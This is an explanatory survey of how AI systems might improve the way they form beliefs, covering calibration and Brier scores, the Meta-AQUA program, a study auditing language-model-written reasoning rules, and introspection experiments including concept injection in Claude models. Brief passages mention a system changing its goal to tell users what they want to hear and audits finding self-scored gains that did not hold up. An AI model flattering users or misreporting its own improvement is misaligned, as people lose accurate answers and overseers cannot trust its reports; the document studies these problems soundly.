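# Epistemic self-improvement in AI systems: revising how beliefs are formed

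## What it means for an AI system to improve how it forms beliefs

Epistemic self-improvement is a change that an AI system makes to how it forms beliefs, based on evidence about its past reasoning, so that its later beliefs are more accurate, better supported, or better matched in confidence to how often they turn out true. The idea belongs to a wider field of research on self-improving AI. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, counts Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which used earlier results to change its later play, among the field's forerunners. Most of the field aims at something other than better beliefs. The survey describes self-improving agents as systems that turn experience into "accumulated capability gains", and researchers usually measure task capability, meaning how often or how well a system completes the tasks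 it receives, whatever confidence it states.

Task capability and belief formation often improve together, but a system can get better at one without getting better at the other. For example, it may learn to book flights more reliably but remain just as confident when it gets the date wrong. *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment in which AI agents revise themselves, has an "agentic" objective for finishing multi-step jobs with computer tools and a separate "knowledge" objective for telling evidence from assumptions, detecting conflicts and calibrating confidence.

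### Beliefs, credences and records

A belief here is a state or output of a system that the system treats as true in its further reasoning and action. If an agent reads that a museum closes on Mondays and then plans a visit for Tuesday, the closing day is one of its beliefs. Having a belief in this sense does not imply consciousness. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that one can consistently credit language models, which produce text by predicting the next word, with degrees of belief while denying that they have any felt experience.

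Whether language models have beliefs in a richer sense is unsettled. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives one argument that they do: models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a belief that is true and especially well supported. The paper grants that carrying information is not enough for belief, and that a belief is a state that counts as correct when it is true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for finding such a state inside a model. The state should be mostly accurate on questions the model is expected to get right, stay consistent when the wording changes, take the same form across subjects such as cities and numbers, and be used by the model in producing its output. They leave open the possibility that no model meets these conditions, and *On the attribution of confidence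 to large language models* finds the case for real degrees of belief plausible at best. The thinner definition is enough for judging improvement, because one can observe what a system does with a claim without settling whether it believes the claim in the richer sense.

A credence is the probability that a system gives to a claim. The system may state it ("I am 80% sure"), or an observer may measure it, for instance from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. The stated and measured values can disagree, and *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists the choice between them as an open problem. An experimenter can encourage people to report their credences truthfully by offering money for accurate forecasts, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot collect the payment and may not care about it.

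A system's reasoning record contains the written steps, credences and sources from its past reasoning, along with how things later turned out. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) gives a detailed design for one. For every important claim, the record stores the claim, its status (observed, retrieved, computed, inferred, assumed, unknown or conflicting), a confidence, the evidence for and against it, and the next check to make. The status label is meant to keep the agent from later remembering an inference as a fact. The design also includes a running estimate of the agent's competence at each type of task, which changes only in response to verified outcomes. The agent's own stated confidence is one input among several.

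### Five things a system can change

Suppose a system dates a treaty to 1874, and the right year is 1878. There are five quite different things it might change afterwards.

An AI system that answered 1874 might change its answer to 1878 when asked to look again. In Ren and colleagues' terms, this changes only the execution state, the temporary working memory that an agent usually discards once the task is over, so the system may answer 1874 again tomorrow.

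An AI system might correct a single belief, such as a wrong year, by storing the right one in a file of notes or in its weights, the numbers inside a model that training sets. Model editing is the deliberate correction of a fact in the weights, and it works imperfectly. Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitted an ideal Bayesian reasoner to the same data. They then gave both the same new facts. The model's probabilities for related claims consistently diverged from the reasoner's, so correcting one belief did not reliably correct the beliefs that follow from it.

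An AI system might change its belief-forming procedure, which consists of the rules, habits of reasoning, weights, or notes that it uses to turn evidence into beliefs. For example, a system might review its past answers about treaties and find that most of the wrong dates came from answers based on a single secondary source. From then on, it looks for another source and lowers its credence when it finds none. This change also applies to treaties that the system has never encountered.

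An AI system might change its code, for example by rewriting the program that runs its searches. It might also change its goals, for example by starting to aim to give the date the user would like to hear. Self-modification is the general term for an agent changing its own code, weights or goals.

Epistemic self-improvement is a change to how an AI system forms beliefs, prompted by evidence about its past reasoning, that makes its later beliefs better. Correcting an answer or a stored fact is ordinary learning. Rewriting the search program counts if the new code weighs sources differently, but not if it only runs faster. A new goal does not count, even if it shifts some beliefs. The ability to examine and revise one's own reasoning while goals and code stay the same is called reflective capacity.

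In practice these distinctions are hard to maintain, especially in the weights. A language model's facts, habits of inference and inclinations are all stored in the same weights, and Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as producing global changes in a model's representations, generalisation and capabilities. Training a model to judge its confidence better may therefore also change what it knows and how it behaves. Notes have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026), the design of the agents stays fixed while a shared body of notes improves, with a filter that keeps only claims that remain usable and supported. Such notes could list a belief, such as "The treaty dates from 1878", right next to a procedure, such as "check treaty dates against another source".

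Whether an edit to an agent's code counts as epistemic also depends on its purpose. The agents in *SelfSearch* (2026) read the records of two earlier editing runs and then revise their own files. Under one set of instructions, they should add a missing capability, and under another, they should improve how they change their approach when evidence contradicts their current plan. Only the second purpose is epistemic, although the act of editing is the same.

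It is also unclear how much of the process a system must control for its improvement to count as self-improvement. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, found that existing self-improving agents rely mostly on loops that human designers fixed in advance, in which people decide what the agent reviews, when, and by what standard. They call such loops extrinsic, and want agents to evaluate and adapt their own learning. Hardly any system built so far would qualify if full control of the loop were required. It seems better to treat control as a matter of degree and to say which parts of the process the system carried out and which parts people did.

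### Three systems and one hundred questions

Calibration and discrimination are two measures of whether a system's beliefs have improved. A system is calibrated if its credences match how often its claims are true, so that seven in ten of the claims it holds at 70% are true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher credence to right answers than to wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the system's credence in each claim and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if false), so a lower score is better.

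The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt a forecaster to put down something other than what he thought. (His version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, and so runs from 0 to 2; the common version for yes-or-no claims runs from 0 to 1.) A little algebra shows why it works. If a claim has a true probability p of being right and the system states q, the expected penalty is

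p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last part does not depend on q, so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used such a score to reward language models for honest confidence during training.

Now take three systems that answer the same 100 questions.

| System | Right answers | Stated confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
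|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 95% on every question | 25 points | 0.2725 |
| B | 70 | 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 points | 0.150 |
| C | 75 | 100% on every question | 25 points | 0.25 |

Suppose system A has two possible successors, B and C. C gets five more answers right than A, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy stays at 25 points. B gets the same number right as A, but its confidence now matches its accuracy. An ordinary benchmark would rank C higher, but B would be more useful to someone who has to decide which answers to rely on.

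The Brier score improves in both successors, which could mislead. In the formula above, System A's score is the sum of 0.25² = 0.0625 for misplaced confidence and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the remaining uncertainty. System C has the same first term, but its second term falls to 0.1875 because it gets more questions right. In weather forecasting, the second term reflects how variable the weather was, and the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert say that it has nothing to do with the quality of the forecast. When a system rates its own answers, however, this term depends on the system's own accuracy. Its Brier score can therefore fall because it has become better at the task, even if its self-knowledge has not improved.

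System B's improvement has two parts. Replacing every 95% in A's forecasts with 70% lowers the score from 0.2725 to 0.21, with no new insight into any single question. The remaining drop, from 0.21 to 0.150, comes from sorting the questions into a strong group and a weak one. Forecasters call the first part reliability and the second resolution. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* sets out the same comparison in general form, between the forecasts as issued, the forecasts after recalibration, and a forecast that always gives the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Sorting is the harder part to acquire because, as Zhu and Ebert note, a statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution.

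A common measure of the sorting alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with ties counting as half. A and C score 0.5, no better than chance, and B scores about 0.79. If B withholds its 40 weak answers, its error rate falls from 30% to 10%, but 16 of the withheld answers are right. A can't lower its error rate this way because all its answers have the same confidence.

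B's figure is realistic. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, though some came from models as old as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They also argue that most recent gains in factual accuracy came from models knowing more facts, and that models have improved much less at distinguishing what they know from what they don't. In the example, this corresponds mostly to moving from A towards C.

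### What calibration leaves out

The version of A that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell from that number which answers are more likely to be right. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned to judge its own reasoning, because it may have learned only its average accuracy.

The averages can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a system states 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 25 right, then states 50% on another 50 and gets 45 right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, but its confidence is off by 40 points in each group. The usual remedy is expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and takes the weighted average. This detects the cancelling errors but doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence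 separates right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compares a model that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time and states 95% when right and 60% when wrong. The first model has the lower calibration error, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The second has the better Brier score, 0.074 against 0.09, where lower is better.

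Discrimination measures also miss some errors in confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same score. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly but every wrong answer still has 99% confidence, which would badly mislead a user who took it at face value. It makes sense to ask for measures of calibration, discrimination and accuracy together.

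None of these measures takes account of the reasons for a belief. A system may conclude that a bridge is safe after reading the inspection report for a different bridge. If the bridge is safe, the belief is true and scores well on every measure. Such shortcuts can survive a long time. For example, researchers trained small programs, called probes, to detect from a language model's internal activity whether a statement was true, and the probes did well on the test sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned to detect something that accompanied truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

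Conversely, a system that reasons well from misleading evidence will end up with false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein would in principle accept reasonableness as a standard, but they choose accuracy because reasonableness is much harder to test. That is a fair choice for finding beliefs inside a model, but accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether a procedure for forming beliefs has improved. The record of the system's reasoning is the obvious place to look for what accuracy scores miss.

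### What to ask of a claimed improvement

We can compare very different systems by asking what each one revised, on what evidence, who or what checked the change, what the system gained, and what went wrong.

An AI system can revise how it forms beliefs using two main kinds of evidence: self-assessment, which is its own judgment of whether a conclusion is correct or justified, and outside evidence, such as a resolved event or a checked proof. Brier's paper gives a small example of outside evidence. He compared 85 rain forecasts with how often it rained and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. The forecaster was a person, but an AI system could likewise compare its past credences with outcomes it did not produce and use the result to correct all its later forecasts.

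Who checks the change is a separate question that is easy to overlook. EURISKO, an early 1980s program that revised its own problem-solving rules, looked highly autonomous. Ren and colleagues recall the criticism that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted its output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. A test score can also be a poor check. If a system tries many revisions and keeps the one with the best score, some of its lead will be due to luck. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) treats the question of when such a score reflects real improvement as a problem in its own right.

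Gains also need careful interpretation. Lu ran a program-repair agent 36,864 times in matched pairs, with and without feedback from failed attempts. The feedback reduced the number of calls to the checker but did not change the range of tasks the agent could solve. A benchmark that limits attempts could easily have made this greater efficiency look like new ability.

A revision can overshoot and leave a system underconfident. Suppose that System B, after an unlucky run, cut its credence on the 60 strong questions from 90% to 70%. If it still got 54 of them right, its Brier score would worsen from 0.150 to 0.174, even though its answers were the same.

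## Programs that diagnose their own reasoning from a trace

A system that detects only that it was wrong, like System B after its unlucky run, can do little more than lower its confidence. To correct itself more precisely, it has to find the step where its reasoning failed. *Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes Meta-AQUA, an early program that did this. Meta-AQUA reads simple stories, explains why the characters act as they do, and keeps a trace of how it reached each explanation. When a story contradicts an explanation, the program looks for the cause in the trace and changes its knowledge to try to prevent the same failure.

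### A dog barks at a vase

Meta-AQUA's stories came from another program, Tale-Spin. In one of them, a police officer and a dog enter the house of a musician called Elvis. The dog sniffs a vase and barks at it. The officer finds marijuana in the vase and arrests Elvis. Meta-AQUA starts with the belief that dogs bark at living things that threaten them. Its memory includes cases of terrorists smuggling guns but nothing about police dogs.

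The program's definition of barking requires a living target, so it treats the vase as an anomaly and generates the question of why the dog barked at it. The explanation it finds in memory is a threat, so it hypothesizes that the vase somehow threatened the dog and sets the question aside until more evidence arrives. The real reason, given near the end of the story, is that the dog barks when it detects the drug.

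Meta-AQUA then stops reading and examines the trace, which records the information available at each step in forming and checking an explanation, the strategy chosen, the reasons for choosing it and the result. The program compares what it expected with what happened in the story and classifies the failure as a contradiction. If it had looked for an explanation and found none, the failure would have been an impasse. It uses this classification to look up a stored explanation pattern, a general account of one way that reasoning goes wrong, and checks that the pattern fits the trace. This pattern describes a learner who meets a new situation, applies an old explanation and sees it refuted. The program fills in the details of the story and identifies three faults: its definition of barking was too narrow, it lacked the explanation about drugs, and it retrieved the threat explanation from memory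 where it did not apply.

Each pattern comes with learning goals, which specify what should change in the program's knowledge. In this case there are two. The program should reconcile its definition of barking with a dog that barks at a vase, and it should keep the two explanations of barking apart in future. A planner, of the kind that researchers use to work out the order in which to stack blocks, then arranges the available learning algorithms into four steps:

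1. Widen the definition of barking so that the target can be any physical object.
2. Generalise the new explanation from this dog and this vase to dogs and containers.
3. Store the new explanation in memory.
4. Relabel both explanations, so that memory supplies the threat when a dog barks at a living thing and the drugs when it barks at a container.

The definition of barking has to be right first because the generalisation relies on it. When a dog barks at a refrigerator in a later story, Meta-AQUA does not flag this as an anomaly, and it predicts contraband before the story mentions any.

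Widening the definition and adding the drug explanation change the program's beliefs, while relabelling the explanations changes how it forms beliefs, because the labels determine which explanation it tries the next time a dog barks.

The diagnosis can be mistaken. In another story, a dog barks at a rug, which is neither alive nor a container. Meta-AQUA retrieves no explanation and starts to treat the case as one of missing knowledge. When it later stores the explanation that the story provides, it finds a similar one already in memory. It merges the two and files the result under dogs that bark at possible hiding places.

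Cox and Ram made the diagnosis easier than it would be in most settings. They had Tale-Spin include the correct explanations in its stories, so the program always received outside evidence of what it should have thought. The trace was also reliable, because the program produced it as it ran. It is much less clear whether a language model's written reasoning shows its real reasoning. People had written the library of failure patterns in advance. Neither the program nor anyone else tested the individual repairs. The algorithm ends with a step for evaluating what the program has learned, but Cox and Ram mark that step as not implemented.

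### What the experiment tested

Cox and Ram ran three versions of Meta-AQUA on the same six sequences of stories, 166 stories in all. The first was the full program described above. The second diagnosed its failures in the same way but then called the matching learning algorithms in random order, without goals or a plan. The third did not learn. Each version earned one point for posing a question about a puzzling or interesting event, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct.

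The full version averaged 93.7 points per sequence, the random-order version 76.0 and the version without learning 46.7. The full version came first in all six sequences, though its lead varied widely. In the sequence where the learning algorithms interfered with each other most, it gave 25 correct answers, compared with 7 for the random-order version and 1 for the version without learning. It also had fewer learning episodes than the random-order version, 8 compared with 26. On one story in that sequence, the random-order version scored below the version without learning because its algorithms had interfered with each other.

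Cox and Ram conclude from this that introspection is necessary for effective learning, but the experiment cannot support so strong a claim. Both learning versions diagnosed their failures, so the difference between them measures the value of setting goals and planning the order of repairs. Cox and Ram left testing a version without diagnosis to future research. A version that always ran the algorithms in one sensible order would also have been a stronger baseline than one that ran them at random.

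Cox and Ram list poor goals, flawed reasoning strategies and bad input among the possible causes of failure, but their working program considered only missing or wrong knowledge and how memory was organised. Fox and Leake's ROBBIE, an introspective case-based reasoner, planned routes and diagnosed itself with a model of its own reasoning instead of a library of past failures. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes their approach as monitoring performance and refining the underlying process only once it proves inadequate.

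### Proposals for today's agents

Recent proposals would have agents built on language models do more of this work. Liu and van der Schaar divide it into three parts. Metacognitive knowledge is an agent's assessment of its abilities, its tasks and the ways it could learn. Metacognitive planning is deciding what to learn and how. Metacognitive evaluation is judging whether the learning worked and adjusting later plans. By these definitions, Meta-AQUA planned its learning but did not evaluate it.

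Liu and van der Schaar argue against loops that people fix in advance because such loops can fail in two ways. First, an agent may move to a new kind of task where the loop no longer works. For example, STaR (2022) trains a model on those of its own written solutions that reach the right answer, so it is of little use where there are no known answers. Second, the agent may become better at producing answers than at judging them, in which case a loop that relies on its judgment will help less and less.

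The proposal is mostly about skill. Its main example of success is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing small programs for new skills. Voyager keeps track of what it can do, chooses its next task accordingly, and outperformed an expert-designed curriculum. But its measures of progress count skills learned and items crafted, and it never changes how it learns. Its beliefs about its own abilities still matter, since an agent that misjudges them will practise the wrong things. Liu and van der Schaar also discuss Generative Agents, a simulation whose characters reflect on their experiences and store the conclusions, such as a new interest in academic research. These conclusions are beliefs that shape what the characters do later, but a fictional character's interests can't be checked against any outside fact.

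Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, deal more directly with belief. They start from human wisdom, which they see as a way of handling problems that calculation cannot solve, for instance because nobody can list the possible outcomes or because the situation is far outside past experience. People handle such problems with rules of thumb and causal stories. The rules often conflict, so people also need metacognitive strategies to seek out missing information, choose between rules, and check that the result makes sense. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist could trust her own judgment or defer to someone better informed. She consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

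Johnson and colleagues list six such processes. Five are mainly about what to believe: recognising the limits of one's knowledge, deferring to expertise, imagining different ways a situation could unfold, judging whether past cases are comparable, and seeking other perspectives. The sixth, balancing people's competing interests, is mainly about what to do.

Johnson and colleagues expect machines with these abilities to be more robust, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer. A wise system would, for example, lower its confidence in unfamiliar situations and look for gaps in its training data. These predictions draw largely on human psychology, and they point out that machines, which have more computation to spare than people, might do best with a different kind of metacognition. They also raise a problem for any system that learns by examining itself. On one theory, people who report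 their reasons are making up a plausible story afterwards rather than observing their own thinking, and the story is often wrong. A system that revised its reasoning based on such a story could end up correcting a step it never took.

### Rules that a language model writes for itself

In *CogRSI*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) let a language model write its own reasoning rules and then checked whether the rules were correct. The study focused on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In a typical story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves them to a box, and the question is where Anna will look.

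The model first marks which characters witnessed each sentence. It then answers six times, usually four times with the marks and twice without, and takes the majority answer. When the answers with and without the marks conflict, or the vote is close, the model uses a short written principle to choose between the two leading answers. In the expert version, the principle is that characters know only what the story shows them witnessing, being told, or working out from their own actions.

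In the self-improving version, the model writes the principle itself, as a library of up to five rules. Each rule pairs a condition with an instruction ("When ...: ...") in at most 60 words. In each of eight rounds, the model answers 80 new questions, reads up to four of its failures of one kind, and proposes to add, revise or retire a rule. Up to four proposals compete. The correct answers come from the story generator ExploreToM, so the model has outside evidence about its answers, but it isn't told what makes a rule correct.

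To enter the library, a proposal must improve accuracy on three fresh sets of 80 questions. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the gains on the three sets, the condition is

(g₁ + g₂ + g₃) / 3 > 3 percentage points,

and at least two of the gains must be zero or better. The margin guards against luck. The accuracy of an unchanged principle varied by 2.7 points between sets. When Zheng and colleagues simulated rounds with four worthless proposals each, a margin of 1 point let one through in 70% of rounds, and a margin of 3 points in about 10%. On a further 120 questions, 14 of the 22 changes admitted under the 1-point margin turned out to help. Under the 3-point margin, one library had admitted 12 changes, of which 10 helped. The numbers are small, but they point the same way as the simulation.

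Zheng and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers, *Self-authored verification is unreliable in heuristic self-improving agents* and *Phantom gains*, as audits that found self-scored gains that did not hold up.

Another variant adds a gate of 96 story pairs. The stories in each pair differ in one fact about who could see what. For example, a character may watch an object being moved in one story and sleep through the move in the other. A pair counts only if the model gets both stories right. The gate blocks a proposal that loses more than three pairs, even if its accuracy is good enough. It also admits a proposal that gains at least six pairs and lowers accuracy by no more than half a point.

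The table compares the resulting principles on eight theory-of-mind benchmarks and on 800 story pairs from one of them, BigToM. The conditions in these pairs were new to every system, though the underlying scenarios were not. GEPA is a general method for optimising prompts. The last column gives the share of proposed rules that failed the audit described below, excluding those for which the audit was inconclusive.

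| Principle | Eight benchmarks (%) | BigToM pairs (%) | Rules that failed the audit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 94.0 | – |
| Written by experts | 73.1 | 94.5 | not run |
| Self-written, 1-point margin | 71.8 | 95.9 | 89.7 |
| Self-written library, 3-point margin | 71.5 | 96.8 | 85.2 |
| Self-written library, 3-point margin and gate | 71.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |
| GEPA | 67.0 | 84.4 | not run |

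The self-written rules beat the expert principle on the BigToM pairs. On the eight benchmarks, they did better than no principle but did not beat the expert one. The gate made no difference on BigToM. GEPA's prompts, which ran to around 2,000 words, raised accuracy on ExploreToM's own stories from 72.6% with no principle to 84.7%, but they made the model worse at almost everything else.

### Checking what the rules say

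A rule can raise accuracy and still be false. For example, "A character who is in the room knows what happens" works only while everyone in the room is awake. To find such errors, Zheng and colleagues built a formal model of a small world in which the correct beliefs follow from who saw or heard what. Characters in one room can leave, return, fall asleep, wake, move an object, change how it looks, peek into its container, or whisper its location, truthfully or not. An event updates the beliefs of everyone who perceives it, and only the listener hears a whisper. They used this model to generate 6,000 small stories with about 85,000 questions.

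Two language models that had not written the rules then each translated every rule into two code functions, one that determined whether the rule applied to a question and one that gave the answer the rule implied. The translators had to follow the wording literally and did not know whether the loop had kept the rule. A rule was invalid if both translations gave the same wrong answer to at least one question. It was valid if this never happened and the translations agreed on at least 80% of questions. The remaining rules were either vacuous, because they almost never applied, or ambiguous.

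Of 573 proposed rules, 286 were invalid, 44 valid, 84 ambiguous and 159 vacuous. The headline figure of 86.7% invalid counts only the 330 rules judged valid or invalid, and the share of all 573 is half. In the first run of the audit, one translator hit its length limit on 253 rules, which left many more of them ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues repeated those translations with a higher limit and reported both results. The invalid share in the first run was similar, at 85% (165 invalid rules and 29 valid ones).

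Rules that raised accuracy were no more likely to be valid. Of the 28 rules that passed the 3-point margin and received a clear verdict, 25 were invalid. Among the rules the loops kept, 29 of 32 were invalid. On average, valid rules lowered accuracy by 1.22 points in the trials and invalid rules by 1.47, a difference well within the noise.

Zheng and colleagues also put a limit on how well any filter based on accuracy gains could separate valid rules from invalid ones. The distributions of gains for the two kinds of rule differ by only 0.16 in total variation, a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The share of valid rules a filter keeps can therefore exceed the share of invalid rules it keeps by at most 0.16. This means its two error rates, the share of valid rules thrown away and the share of invalid rules kept, add up to at least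 0.84, compared with 1 for a coin toss.

One rule that passed the gate applies to questions about whether A believes that B knows about an event. If B was present, the rule is to assume that A does believe this. This fails if B was asleep. No character sleeps in ExploreToM, and none of the gate's pairs covers what one character thinks another knows, so neither test could catch the error. But situations missing from ExploreToM explain only some of the failures. Of the 286 invalid rules, 116 failed only in such situations, and the other 170 failed at least once in situations of a kind that ExploreToM does contain.

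### How a false rule can help

The model seems to use its rules as hints. Zheng and colleagues wrote out 1,139 of the counterexamples as stories and had the model answer them with and without the rule each one contradicts. Adding the rule turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 8.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for ordinary stories. They also tested the gated libraries with the conditions removed from all the rules, and again with each rule given a different rule's condition. Accuracy on the BigToM pairs fell by about half a point or less in both tests.

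When Meta-AQUA relabelled an explanation, the label controlled when the program would use that explanation again. In CogRSI, a rule's condition is only text, which the model can ignore, so the library of rules is a poor guide to what the model has learned to do. A person who read the rules to find out how the model reasons would be misled, and another model that followed them more strictly might be too.

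The audit is severe, however, because a single wrong answer among some 85,000 questions makes a rule invalid. The figures therefore show how many rules have exceptions, not how often the rules are wrong. Many of the rules use the word "assume", as people do when they state a default. Meta-AQUA's lesson about dogs and containers would fail a test like this if one dog barked at a container of food. Johnson and colleagues would expect useful rules of thumb to fail in some conditions, and would rely on the reasoner to notice when. CogRSI's reader partly does this, because it has already marked who saw what and can set a rule aside when it conflicts with the story. The audit also covers only what people can see or hear in a single room, and both translators could misread a rule's intended meaning.

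Some failures are real errors, though. One gated library includes a rule that a character who missed an object's last move will look where the object really is, which is the opposite of what the expert principle implies. Zheng and colleagues suggest running the audit inside the loop, so that a rule has to be correct as well as useful before it enters the library. With the present proposals, only 3 of the 28 rules that passed the accuracy margin would survive, leaving the library almost empty. The model would first have to get better at proposing true rules.

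## Introspection experiments on language models

Meta-AQUA could look for the faulty step in its reasoning because it recorded an exact trace as it ran. A language model's two possible substitutes for that trace are its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering, and its self-reports, which are the answers it gives when asked how sure it is or why it said something. A system could learn from either source, but only if that source shows how the model actually reached its answer.

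Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes information a model contains, information it uses, and information available to its self-assessment. A model contains whatever an outside examiner could in principle recover from its internal states. It uses the information that affects which answers it gives and which it keeps when challenged. Information is available to self-assessment if it affects the model's judgments of whether its answers are justified. Agolli uses the distinction to argue about when an agent should act on its own doubts, but it is also a good way to sort introspection experiments.

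### Signs of error that self-assessment misses

A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers called activations. Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect wrong answers from the activations at the answers' words. They compared this with several other methods, including asking the model whether its answer was true. According to Agolli, for one model on one set of questions, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own verdict, so the activations contained evidence of errors that the verdict did not reflect.

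The classifiers transferred poorly to other sets of questions, so they may have learned signs of error specific to one kind of question. They had also trained on examples labeled right or wrong, which could explain some of their lead. A model can also contain information without using it. Orgad and colleagues found that a model may encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one.

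Kumaran and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's confidence affects whether it changes its answer. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, and then offered it contrary advice. Gemma 3 12B, the only model in the confidence analysis, changed its answers readily until its confidence reached a certain level, above which it abruptly stopped doing so. In 2026, Kumaran and colleagues reported causal evidence that internal representations of confidence also drive a model's decisions to abstain from answering.

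The confidence that models put into words seems to have less influence. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it fails to guide abstention even when the penalties for error make abstaining the best choice. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 4, and abstaining earns nothing. A model with credence p in its answer can expect

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

points from answering, so it should answer only when p is above 80%. A model that states 60% and answers anyway can expect to lose a point.

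Together, these results suggest that the confidence a model acts on may differ from the confidence it reports, though nobody has shown this for a single system across all the tasks. If so, a system that reviews its stated confidences to find out why it answers too often will not be examining the confidences it acted on.

All of this work concerns whether answers are correct. A correct answer can come from bad reasoning, as when the bridge was judged safe on the basis of another bridge's inspection report. Agolli notes that no study has yet measured an internal signal of whether the reasoning was sound.

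### Models that predict themselves

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model did better, though only on simple tasks. This suggests that on those tasks it drew on something beyond such records.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the first model may simply have simulated itself. Someone who wants to know how they would answer "What is the capital of France?" can just answer it. This uses access to their own mind that nobody else has, but it doesn't show them how they remembered the answer. A model with this ability could predict some of its mistakes without being able to explain them.

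An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) comes closer to what a self-revising system needs. They trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a choice, and the models then reported those weights accurately. The models were therefore correctly describing part of how they reach conclusions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training instead of observing their reasoning as it happened. Such facts could become outdated once the procedure changed.

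Other apparent successes may not require access to internal states. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence that contradicted what they had learned in training, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They used the activations to measure how strongly the model held the true belief and the false one, and sorted the results into three groups. After seeing 30 examples, the model had to predict the group for new cases. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time for the true belief and 54% for the false one.

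Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task but gave it only the model's initial, context-free representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It was right 50% and 55% of the time. They suspect that it relied on something as simple as how common the names are. The comparison shows that the model could have reached its score without examining its beliefs, but not that it used the same shortcut, because the classifier had more examples to learn from.

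### Injecting a concept

Conversation alone cannot settle whether a model's self-reports are genuine, because its training data contain many descriptions of inner life that it can imitate. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore changed the internal states of Claude models and asked them what they detected. To find a pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the activations just before a model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern, v, to the activations h at one layer while the model worked on a different prompt:

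h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the injection.

The researchers told the model in the prompt that they could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already started writing about bread, for example, could infer the injection from its own text.

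Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. To check whether injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no such effect. But when he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 responses suggested the model had detected anything. Even with the explanation, the model once replied "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after an injection of "ocean".

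Another of Lindsey's experiments is more like a review of past reasoning. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if it were the model's reply. In the next turn, Opus 4.1 usually described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the activation pattern for "bread" before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model evidently uses its earlier internal states to judge whether a reply was intentional. Those states work a little like Meta-AQUA's trace, and here a false trace led to a wrong judgment.

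### An alarm without a diagnosis

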